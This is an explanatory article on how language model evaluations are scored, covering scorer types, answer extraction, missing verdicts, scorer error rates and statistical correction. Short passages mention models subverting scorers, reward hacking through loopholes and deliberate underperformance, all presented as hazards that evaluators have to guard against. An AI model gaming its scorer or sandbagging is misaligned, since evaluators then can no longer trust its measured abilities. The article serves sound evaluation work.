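# Scoring language model evaluations with several scorers, null baselines and adversarial checks

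## How an evaluation turns model outputs into a reported result

A language model evaluation is a test in which the evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades its outputs and reports a number, such as 72% accuracy. An evaluation harness is the software that sends out the tasks, records and grades the outputs, and computes the totals. Two well-known examples are Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the LM Evaluation Harness, whose lead developers come from the research organisation EleutherAI. The reported number depends on several choices about grading, and evaluators have few settled conventions for making them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

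### From one answer to a headline number

Suppose a quiz has 100 questions about capital cities. One is "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the target answer, an example from *Standard Scorers*, a page of UK AISI's Inspect manual. Each question is an item. One run of the model on an item is an attempt, and what the model returns is its output. A scorer turns the output into a verdict, here correct or incorrect. Other sources call an item a sample, task or document. They call an attempt a trial, epoch or repeat, and a scorer a grader.

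Even on this item, the score depends on the scorer. Inspect includes three simple scorers that compare text. One requires the whole output to equal the target, another by default requires the output to end with the target, and a third checks whether the target appears anywhere in the output. They would score five possible outputs as follows.

| Output | Whole output equals "Paris" | Output ends with "Paris" | "Paris" appears anywhere |
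|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | correct | correct | correct |
| The capital of France is Paris | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Paris is the capital of France | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Lyon, not Paris | incorrect | correct | correct |
| The City of Light | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

The wrong answer "Lyon, not Paris" passes two of the three scorers, while "The City of Light", a fair description of Paris, fails all three. Small differences in how the text is prepared can also change the score. The exact-match function in NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit converts the output to lower case and strips spaces and punctuation before comparing, so "Paris." with a full stop still counts as a match.

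LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* describes the remaining steps. Before scoring, a filter may extract the relevant part of the output, such as the text after "The answer is". The harness then scores each output, reduces the scores from repeated attempts to one score per item, and aggregates the item scores into a single figure. Some evaluations also have a panel of several scorers grade the same output, then combine their verdicts using a rule such as majority vote.

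Suppose the model attempts the France question five times and gets it right four times. Inspect averages the attempts by default, so the item scores 0.8. The LM Evaluation Harness keeps only the first attempt by default, so the item scores 0 if that attempt was the failure and 1 otherwise. If the evaluator requires at least one success in five, the item scores 1, but if all five attempts must succeed, it scores 0. All of these scores are valid. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that the method of combining attempts affects what an evaluation measures. An average describes typical performance, while a five-out-of-five rule describes reliability.

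The last step is usually a plain average over items. If the other 99 questions contribute 71.2 points, the France question brings the total to 72.0 when the harness averages its attempts, 72.2 under the at-least-one rule and 71.2 under the all-five rule. One question changes the result very little, but an evaluator normally applies the same rule to all 100. Evaluators also choose how to average. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, the average over all questions differs from the average of the subject scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) notes that authors often do not report which average they used.

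Alongside the average, a harness normally reports a standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary across draws of similar items. An evaluation with several scorers and metrics therefore produces a small table of numbers, and someone has to choose the headline figure. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect uses the first metric of the first scorer unless the evaluator names another. If the first scorer is a quick sanity check, its result becomes the headline figure by default.

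### Four kinds of scorer

Text comparison is the cheapest way to grade. It suits questions with one short answer, especially multiple-choice questions, and produces the same score every time, but it marks correct answers wrong when they are worded unexpectedly. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the LM Evaluation Harness, call this the Key Problem of language model evaluation. They point out that one idea can be worded in many ways, and that the best automated tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being evaluated. Multiple choice avoids this problem by restricting what the model may answer, but it is a narrower test, since choosing "Paris" from four options is easier than producing it.

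Another kind of scorer checks whether the work succeeded, regardless of how the output is worded. For a programming task, it runs the code against a test suite. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. For a task that changes something in the world, the scorer inspects the resulting state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the scorer checks the database for a reservation. Executed tests and state checks suit software and office tasks well, though they verify only the conditions that someone thought to specify. They can't score the France question because its answer is text, with no code to run or state to inspect.

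A model judge is a language model that reads the output and grades it, usually against a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria). UK AISI's *Model Grading* recommends model judges for open-ended answers and for facts embedded in a longer narrative. If the reference answer is "Paris", a competent judge would probably accept "The City of Light" and reject "Lyon, not Paris". Model judges cost more than text comparison and can grade the same output differently from one run to the next. According to Anthropic's guide, a model judge needs calibration against human graders before anyone relies on it.

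Human graders can handle the widest range of outputs, including essays and research plans that have no answer key. They are slow and expensive, and scarce for specialised subjects. Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the gold standard. Biderman and colleagues are more cautious, citing research that found human assessments flawed or biased, particularly on factual correctness. They consider expert training a remedy, but one that does not scale. The two positions are compatible if people grade a sample of outputs and the evaluator uses those grades to check an automated scorer, which is roughly what both Anthropic and the International Network advise.

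Anthropic classes text comparison and executed tests as code-based graders and prefers them wherever the task allows. It uses model judges where flexibility is necessary and people for validation. This is a sensible default because it saves money and makes results repeatable. But accuracy matters more than repeatability, and a code-based grader can make the same mistake on every run. For example, a scorer that only checks whether an answer contains "Paris" will always accept the wrong answer "Lyon, not Paris".

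### False accepts and false rejects

A scorer can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong or unearned output that the scorer marks as correct, like "Lyon, not Paris" in the table. A false reject is a correct output that the scorer marks as wrong, like "The City of Light". Anthropic describes a false reject in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational research, where the grader expected 96.124991… and penalised the answer 96.12. An audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the tests assumed a particular location, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail.

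In a test of ability, false accepts raise the score and false rejects lower it. Suppose a model correctly solves 60 of 100 items. A scorer that accepts 5 of the 40 wrong outputs, and makes no other error, gives a score of 65%. If it also rejects 5 of the 60 right outputs, the score is 60%, which matches the true figure even though ten verdicts are wrong. The errors happen to cancel for this model, but the same scorer could raise or lower another model's score by several points if that model phrases its answers differently or gets a different share of them right.

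In a test of harmful behaviour, the score counts undesirable replies, such as those that help with a crime. A positive verdict from the scorer means "harmful", so a false positive makes the model look more dangerous, whereas in the quiz it made the model look more capable. Suppose 2 of a model's 100 replies are harmful. If the scorer flags both, and also flags 5 of the 98 harmless replies, the reported rate is 7% instead of 2%. In a test of dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for making a weapon, a false positive makes the model look both more capable and more dangerous than it is.

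The opposite mistake, passing a harmful reply as harmless, makes a model look safer than it is. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, calls the frequency of this mistake the false-safe rate. The benchmark's designers combined scorers to minimise it. They reason that most tested models have had safety training, so harmful replies are rare and each one matters. If 2 of 100 replies are harmful, a scorer that misses one of them halves the measured rate of harmful replies.

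Which error deserves more attention therefore depends on the claim. Incentives also matter. Biderman and colleagues observe that developers' evaluations also serve as advertisements. If so, a developer has good reason to look for false rejects, which lower its scores, and less reason to look for false accepts.

### Evaluation harness and agent scaffold

An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command, and to decide what to do next based on the results. The tools, prompts and control loop that allow this are the agent scaffold. Many writers also call the scaffold a harness, which causes a lot of confusion. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from a horse's tack to the test harness of software engineering, then to the evaluation harness, and finally to the "agent harness", his term for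 the scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also uses "harness" for the structure around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, "harness" for the loop that calls the model and executes its tool calls, and "eval harness" for the software that runs a fixed set of test scenarios.

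Macedo separates the two senses by timing, with the agent's harness acting during the task and the evaluation harness afterwards. This works for grading but fits less well with Anthropic's definition, under which an evaluation harness also supplies the instructions and tools and runs the tasks. Purpose is probably a better criterion. The agent's harness, or scaffold, helps the model do the task, while the evaluation harness sets the task and grades the result. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, keeps the two separate in its code. Its evaluation harness accepts any scaffold that offers one simple function, which takes a task and returns responses, and it can run the scaffold in an environment separate from the benchmark's own machinery (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

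A new scaffold changes what the model does, so the evaluator has to run the model again. Changing only the scorer can change the result without another run, since Inspect lets an evaluator rescore stored logs, according to UK AISI's *Scoring*. Because an agent's outputs depend on its scaffold, its score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks cannot support comparisons between models unless the developers disclose the scaffold (the "harness" of their title). Disclosure alone does not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, so they propose either using one scaffold for every model or testing a grid in which both vary.

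### Why scoring became a concern in its own right

When most benchmarks were multiple-choice quizzes, a scorer was a few lines of code that compared letters. Scoring became more complicated when evaluators began to ask for explanations, summaries and plans, which can't be checked against a list of acceptable strings, and turned to language models as judges. These judges made errors of their own, which also had to be measured.

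The other change came with agents. OpenAI's playbook describes earlier evaluations as treating a model like a chatbot, which answered a question and left someone else to judge the answer. An agent works inside the environment that holds the task, and sometimes the tests and answer files too. NIST argues that the scoring function must therefore capture what the evaluator intended and also resist subversion by the model under test. This is much harder when the model can write and run code, because it can then pass in many ways the evaluator didn't foresee. Some of these involve no bad intent. For example, a file left over from an earlier attempt may contain the answer.

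The International Network worries that once evaluators decide to grade by machine, they tend to favour tasks that a machine can grade, so the evaluation may end up measuring a convenient substitute for the ability they cared about. Making the scorer more accurate would not correct this.

### Questions for any reported score

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and much of it applies to other evaluations. For human grading, they ask who graded the outputs, how the graders worked and how far they agreed with each other. For a model judge, they ask which model it was, how the developers modified it, and whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or other automated graders. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it in full and still have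 run a poor test.

A reported result should include how many times the model attempted each item and how the evaluator combined the attempts. "Solved 80% of tasks" can mean 80% on a single try or 80% with the best of ten, and the second is a much easier standard. The result should also include the number of items and a measure of uncertainty.

Readers need a baseline to interpret a score. On four-option questions, for example, random guessing earns about 25%. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a human comparison or, if there is none, an explanation of why and another point of reference. One reference that takes little effort to produce is a null baseline, the score of a procedure that lacks the tested ability, such as an agent that does nothing.

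A report should explain what the evaluators did to catch scores the model had not earned. OpenAI's list of hazards includes reward hacking, where the model gains credit through a loophole, and contamination, where the test material was in its training data or within its reach during the test. It also includes refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, most of which lower a score. Evaluators can also test the scorer by attacking it before they rely on it. If these checks found problems, the report should give the number of successes the evaluators disallowed, their reasons, and the score before and after.

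## Deciding what counts as a verdict

Before a scorer can compare an answer with the target, the answer has to be extracted from the output. The harness also needs rules for which wordings count as equal to the target and for how to treat items that end without an answer or a readable grade. Many evaluators leave these choices to default settings, though they can change the score greatly. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), the same saved outputs from the open model Qwen3-8B scored 18.55% under one scorer and 96.35% under another.

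### Finding the answer

Models usually explain their reasoning before they answer, so the harness has to find the answer in a longer text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and scored the saved outputs with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the output gave 90.37%. Accepting only a number after the marker "####" gave a lower score, 87.87%, partly because some outputs carried on past the marker. A more permissive rule doesn't always give a higher score. One that looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign gave only 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

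No rule can recover an answer the model never reached. Harnesses cap the length of an output in tokens (word fragments). Verma found that with a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of outputs hit the limit and the model scored 51.55%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit the limit and the model scored 93.18%. The problem is worse for models that write long reasoning before answering. With its reasoning mode on and 256 tokens in total, the same model used all of them for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

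On multiple-choice questions, a harness can skip extraction and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters, but it has to read them at the right place. In Verma's test on 1,000 MMLU questions, one model scored 75% to 77% with three workable set-ups. A fourth set-up read the probabilities at the start of a chat-style reply, where the model did not reliably put its letter, and gave 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The corresponding gap between set-ups was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 points for a Mistral model, so no standard correction would work.

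The prompt and the extraction rule also have to match. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), one model scored 20.8% or 93.9% on a civics test, depending on the prompt and extraction rule. For the lower score, the harness sent only the question and searched the reply for an option letter, once extracting "W", which was not an option. For the higher score, the prompt included an instruction to end with the letter inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer. The two prompts produced different outputs, so extraction alone does not explain the whole gap.

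### Deciding which answers are equal

After extracting an answer, the harness must still determine whether "0.5" matches "1/2". *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* measures the effects of extraction and matching separately, using 4,000 outputs on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The lowest score came from a scorer that searched for a line beginning "Answer:" and compared strings. The prompt specified that line, but Qwen3-8B had learned in training to box its answers and often omitted it. Extracting boxed answers as well raised the score by 59.6 points to 78.15%. Replacing the string comparison with software that tests whether two expressions are algebraically equal added another 18.2 points, because it could match expressions such as 2√2 and √8.

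A public leaderboard had similar faults. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) re-evaluated 3,751 models on 1,324 hard maths problems with a new answer checker, Math-Verify. The old checker missed answers not given in a set closing sentence, could not read many intervals and matrices, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, or about 61 problems, but the gains were very uneven. DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled their scores.

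*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites Math-Verify's developers as finding that assumptions about answer format understated performance by 5.3%. The figure probably comes from a comparison in the software's description, which the index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The comparison lists a score on the MATH benchmark of 8.02% under a checker labelled "Harness" and 13.28% under Math-Verify. If so, the 5.3% is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase in the score is about two-thirds.

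Matching can be too loose as well as too strict. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, matches whole words only, so "10" does not match "100". Its number matcher treats "thirteen" as 13 but requires exact equality unless the task allows a tolerance. On a set of collected runs, these checks agreed with a model judge 99.87% of the time.

### Text matching on WebArena

WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, scores some tasks by text matching and others with a model judge or a state check. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper introduces a checklist for agent benchmarks, concluded that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 5.2%. In the introduction, they attribute this to string matching. In the detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and also attribute the overstatement to the model judge. Their blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives 1.6% to 5.2% in absolute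 terms. The paper's case study of WebArena describes the faults but not how the researchers arrived at the figure.

If the scorer only checks that the target appears somewhere in the answer, an agent can pass by listing everything on the page. On tasks whose target is "N/A", the model judge accepts an empty reply. In the best-known example, an agent answered 45 minutes plus 8 when the correct travel time was 63 minutes, and WebArena's model judge marked the answer correct. Because the judge made this error, the 5.2% is best read as a rough estimate for matching and judging together.

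A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), found errors in the opposite direction. It examined 23 runs that WebArena had marked as failures and found that answer matching had wrongly rejected five of them (21.7%). In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that the task asked for. Across five benchmarks, 15.3% of the audited failure verdicts were wrong, some because the tasks were broken.

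The two findings are compatible, because an audit of failures cannot reveal false accepts. Suppose WebArena passes an agent on 40 of 100 tasks. If 5 of those passes were false accepts and 21.7% of the 60 failures were really successes, the true score would be about 48%. WebArena may therefore understate agents' scores on balance, but 23 runs are too few to be confident, since they are consistent with a false-reject rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

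Reviewers can correct such errors by hand without losing the original result. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers keep the automatic score and examine every failed run. They change a failure to a success only if the evidence shows that the agent met the task's requirements and that the automatic evaluator rejected it for a documented reason, such as an overly strict string match. They give the state of the website more weight than the agent's own account, and they record the rule and evidence for each correction. Reviewing only failures can raise a score but not lower it, so a balanced audit would also sample the successes.

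### The same outputs under several harnesses

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) checked the common claim that reinforcement learning on maths problems also improves a model in other subjects, by running extractors from six public code repositories, including the LM Evaluation Harness, on the same saved outputs. On 500 school science questions, Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained this way. Two extractors that read only boxed answers showed a gain of 30.6 points. One that also read letters in the surrounding text showed a gain of 1.0 point, and one that looked for an "Answer:" line showed a loss of 1.8 points. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains from different extractors differed by a median of 15 points.

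The cause was mostly a change in how the models presented their answers. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the same B in a box. Lyu wrote another extractor that reads a stated answer in either form. For four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, it removed 82% of the gain on multiple-choice questions outside maths. An independent check, in which language models read a sample of the responses, gave 77%. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, the share was only 2.1%, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and used the box-reading extractors on benchmarks whose own repositories don't use them, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results.

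Training can change a model's output format in ways that raise its score under one scorer and lower it under another. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also covers a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained to give shorter answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest scorer but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the algebraic scorer. Letting the algebraic scorer read plain-text answers after "Answer:" recovered 3.23 points, so most of that fall also came from extraction.

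Stronger models also lose points this way. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics contest whose scorer compares answers by position, one missing line can misalign all the answers after it. Lightly cleaning up the outputs raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1, while the scores of runs that were already tidy did not change. The effect on comparisons is sometimes negligible. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved extraction on its Korean data and rescored it, and the rankings by category stayed nearly the same.

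Using the same extractor for every model can still treat models unequally. The leaderboard for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* once read the boxed answer and searched the text only when there was no box. A model that boxed 6% of its answers ranked two places above one that boxed 95%, because the lenient search scored most of the first model's answers and the strict rule scored most of the second's. The benchmark's developers now require every model to box its answers, and they publish the share of readable answers beside the accuracy.

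Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If the prompt states the format clearly, ignoring it is a failure to follow instructions, and Zhu and colleagues treat it as one. Hugging Face takes the opposite view for a test of mathematical ability, where the wording of the final sentence is irrelevant. An evaluator can report both a strict and a lenient score for the same outputs to show how much the result depends on format.

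### Missing answers and missing grades

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out three outcomes for an item in Inspect. The scorer can return a verdict, which counts in the average. If scoring fails, for example because of a lost connection or a bug, Inspect records an error and no score. The scorer can also finish without reaching a verdict, usually because it cannot find a grade in a model judge's reply. Inspect then marks the item as unscored and leaves it out of the average.

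Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark the evaluated model's answer incorrect if it doesn't follow the requested format. Empty answers and refusals, where the scorer detects them, also score zero by default. If a model judge's output doesn't follow the format for grades, the item goes unscored, because the judge is part of the measuring instrument and its failure is not evidence about the evaluated model.

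UK AISI illustrates the policy with four items: one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade. By default, Inspect stops the run at the first error. If the evaluator lets it continue, the accuracy is 1/2, though other rules give different results.

| Treatment of the two missing verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave both out | 1/2 |
| Count both as wrong | 1/4 |
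| Count both as right | 3/4 |

If the error happens while the model is still working, the evaluator can have Inspect score the unfinished work. If that work is wrong, the sample counts in the denominator and the result becomes 1/3, with only the sample with the unreadable grade excluded.

The last two rows of the table give the limits on the true accuracy for the four items. In a larger run with few missing verdicts, the limits are close together. With 600 right answers, 380 wrong ones and 20 unscored items, the limits are 60% and 62%, and the score is 61.2% if the evaluator leaves out the unscored items. Leaving items out is harmless if they resemble the rest, but a judge may well fail more often on long or unusual outputs, which could come from harder items.

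*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case. Gemma-4 gave only two readable outputs in 1,000, and both were correct. It would score 100% if the evaluator excluded the unreadable outputs and 0.2% if it counted them as wrong. Neither score is good evidence of what the model knows about security.

Other evaluators have chosen differently from UK AISI. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) left out empty, refused and unreadable answers, which made little difference because only 71 of 102,048 responses went unscored. *ABCD* (2026) replaced a missing answer with a random choice, which earns a quarter of a point on average on a four-option question.

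In a test of dangerous knowledge, counting refusals as wrong answers underestimates a model that could have answered correctly but refused. Excluding refusals can also mislead if the model refuses mainly the questions it could have answered correctly. The evaluator should at least report the refusal rate separately.

Harnesses differ in how much of this they leave to the evaluator. The LM Evaluation Harness can apply several sets of filters to one output before scoring. In its manual's example, a "strict-match" filter extracts the digits after "The answer is", and a "flexible-match" filter compares the whole output, ignoring case. If the target is 42, the output "The answer is 42" passes the strict filter and fails the flexible one, so the names are a poor guide to which filter is more lenient. lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.scorers* documents the code behind these steps. Two other widely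 used harnesses are HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and LightEval. CRFM's *Metrics* and Hugging Face's *Metrics* document their respective scoring.

| Harness | Extraction | Missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Pattern scorers search the output for an answer | A malformed answer scores zero; an unreadable grade stays out of the average |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Filters chosen for each task; by default the output passes through unchanged | Standard scorers return numbers, with no separate unscored outcome |
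| HELM | Compares the output with every reference and keeps the best match | In classification, an output outside the known classes counts as a negative prediction for every class |
| LightEval | Optional clean-up of output and reference; a function from the evaluator reads judges' replies | No general rule |

An evaluator who moves a benchmark from one harness to another can therefore change the denominator without meaning to.

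### What to log for rescoring

To rescore a run, another person needs the original outputs, saved before any filter changed them. Generating outputs is the expensive part. Lyu did all the later analysis on a laptop. For each attempt, the log should contain:

- the prompt, the full output and the reason generation stopped, which HELM records by default in its basic metrics;
- the extracted answer, the reference answer, and the exact rules for extraction and comparison, with the software version;
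- the instructions to any model judge and its complete reply;
- the verdict, or the reason there is none.

Verma adds details that are easy to forget, such as how the scorer handles units, percentages and outputs with several candidate answers. UK AISI provides standard reason codes that separate a badly formatted answer, a refusal and an empty reply from a failure of the judge or the scorer. The summary should also give the number of scored, unscored and errored items, and the share of outputs in which the extractor found an answer.

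These records have to cover individual attempts, because averaging can hide missing verdicts. If a model attempts an item twice, and one attempt is correct while the other goes unscored, Inspect's default average gives the item full marks and the summary shows no unscored items.

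## Measuring how often a single scorer is wrong

To measure how often a scorer is wrong, an evaluator can have people grade some of the same outputs and compare their verdicts with the scorer's. The comparison gives the scorer's sensitivity (Se), which is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its specificity (Sp), which is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Low sensitivity means many false rejects, and low specificity means many false accepts. With both figures, the evaluator can estimate how far the scorer has shifted the reported score and, under some conditions, correct that score.

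### Testing a scorer against human labels

The sample needs enough correct outputs to estimate sensitivity and enough wrong ones to estimate specificity. If people judge 100 outputs correct and the scorer accepts 90 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 83% to 94%. A random sample may contain too few of one kind. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time, 100 random outputs will include only about five wrong ones.

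The sample should also include hard cases, such as correct answers in an unusual form and wrong answers that sound expert. These are rare in an ordinary run, so evaluators often label more of them than a random sample would contain, and then have to weight the results by each group's share of the run. Suppose 10% of a run's outputs are hard, and the evaluator labels 100 hard and 100 easy ones. If the scorer misjudges 30 of the hard ones and 2 of the easy ones, its error rate is 16% in the sample but an estimated 4.8% in the whole run. Sensitivity and specificity need the same weighting.

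*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft tests the scorers in PyRIT, its toolkit for attacking models to find harmful behaviour. Early versions detected refusals by looking for words such as "Sorry". The model judges that followed were more flexible, but they flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and passed harmful ones that came with disclaimers and polite wording. To measure these errors, Microsoft's red team and outside experts collected and graded several hundred replies. Microsoft treats each combination of judge model, instructions, rubric and temperature (a setting that controls randomness) as a separate scorer, because changing any of them can change the verdicts.

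Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for scorers that decide whether an attack succeeded, so a positive verdict means a successful attack. Two of them use GPT-4o and have similar accuracy but opposite weaknesses. One counts any non-refusal as a success, while the other has GPT-4o judge directly whether the reply met the attacker's objective. Microsoft calls sensitivity "recall", and the specificities below are calculated from its published figures.

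| Scorer | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported success rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything but a refusal | 83% | 96% | 72% | 35% |
| Direct question | 81% | 70% | 92% | 15% |

In 1,000 replies with 100 successful attacks, the refusal-based scorer would count 96 of the successes and 256 of the failures as successful. The model would look more than twice as vulnerable as it does when scored with the direct question, although the two scorers' accuracy differs by only two points.

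Microsoft publishes precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, instead of the specificity shown in this table. Precision is harder to apply to another test because it depends on how common successful attacks are. The refusal-based scorer has a precision of 76% on Microsoft's labelled replies, about half of which were successful attacks. In the example with 100 successes in 1,000, its precision would be 27%.

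### Why raw agreement misleads

Many evaluators justify using a model judge by citing how often it agrees with people. The comparison goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. According to a summary in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

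Agreement between human graders is a useful reference, because a scorer can't consistently match graders who contradict one another. How much agreement to expect depends heavily on the task. People may reasonably disagree about which of two essays is better, but 80% agreement would be poor for a scorer of school arithmetic. If the human graders often disagree, the evaluator should settle the disputed labels before using them to estimate the scorer's errors.

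A high agreement figure can also come from a useless scorer. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, a scorer that accepts everything agrees with the human graders 90% of the time, yet its specificity is zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random but kept the same overall share of positive ones. For the scorer that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. A perfect scorer has a kappa of 1.

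Kappa still combines both kinds of error in one number. For Microsoft's two scorers it is 0.67 and 0.62, which again makes them look alike. It also changes with the share of outputs that are correct. A scorer with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are correct and 0.59 when a tenth are. Kappa is good for exposing a scorer that looks accurate only because the sample is unbalanced, but sensitivity and specificity are more useful for interpreting a score.

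A judge with high agreement can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the evaluator uses its answers as the key. Model A gets 85 questions right and Model B gets 95, and both sets include all of the judge's 80. The judge is therefore also wrong on every question that either model gets wrong, and because there are only two options, their wrong answers match. Model A matches the key on 95 questions (80 + 15) and Model B on only 85 (80 + 5), so the evaluator ranks the weaker model higher.

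Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal happens whenever the evaluated models get right everything the judge gets right, and more. They also tested a less artificial case, in which Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one. In general, a judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of outputs can misstate a model's score by up to 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

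### Correcting the reported score

Let θ be the true success rate and p the share of outputs that the scorer accepts. The scorer accepts a share Se of the correct outputs, which make up θ of the total. It also accepts a share 1 − Sp of the wrong outputs, which make up the remaining 1 − θ. Adding the two gives

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

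θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, but it works for any scorer that gives one of two verdicts.

If a model truly succeeds on 40% of 1,000 items and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the scorer accepts 360 of the 400 correct outputs and 60 of the 600 wrong ones. The observed score is therefore 42%. The correction gives (0.42 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.8, or 40%.

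The bias here is only two points, but it would be larger for a much weaker or much stronger model. Lee and colleagues use an example scorer with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, shown here beside the more accurate scorer.

| True success rate | Observed, Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.9 | Observed, Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 40% | 42% | 54% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% |
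| 90% | 82% | 84% |

Errors raise low scores, because there are many wrong outputs to accept by mistake, and lower high scores, because there are many correct outputs to reject. They also make models look more alike, because the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. With a J of 0.8, a gap of 10 points appears as 8. A scorer with a J of zero accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so no formula can recover the true score from its verdicts.

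An evaluator who has to show that a failure rate is below a limit can correct for the scorer's errors by adjusting the limit instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with error rates estimated from a small labelled set. Suppose a safety test allows 5% harmful replies, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones. The judge would flag 14% of replies from a model exactly at the limit (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), so the limit on the share of replies it flags becomes 14%.

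### Why the correction widens the interval

The corrected score is less certain than the raw score appears to be. Dividing by J enlarges any random error in p, and sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one formula, where n is the number of outputs graded by the judge alone, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled outputs that are correct and wrong:

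variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

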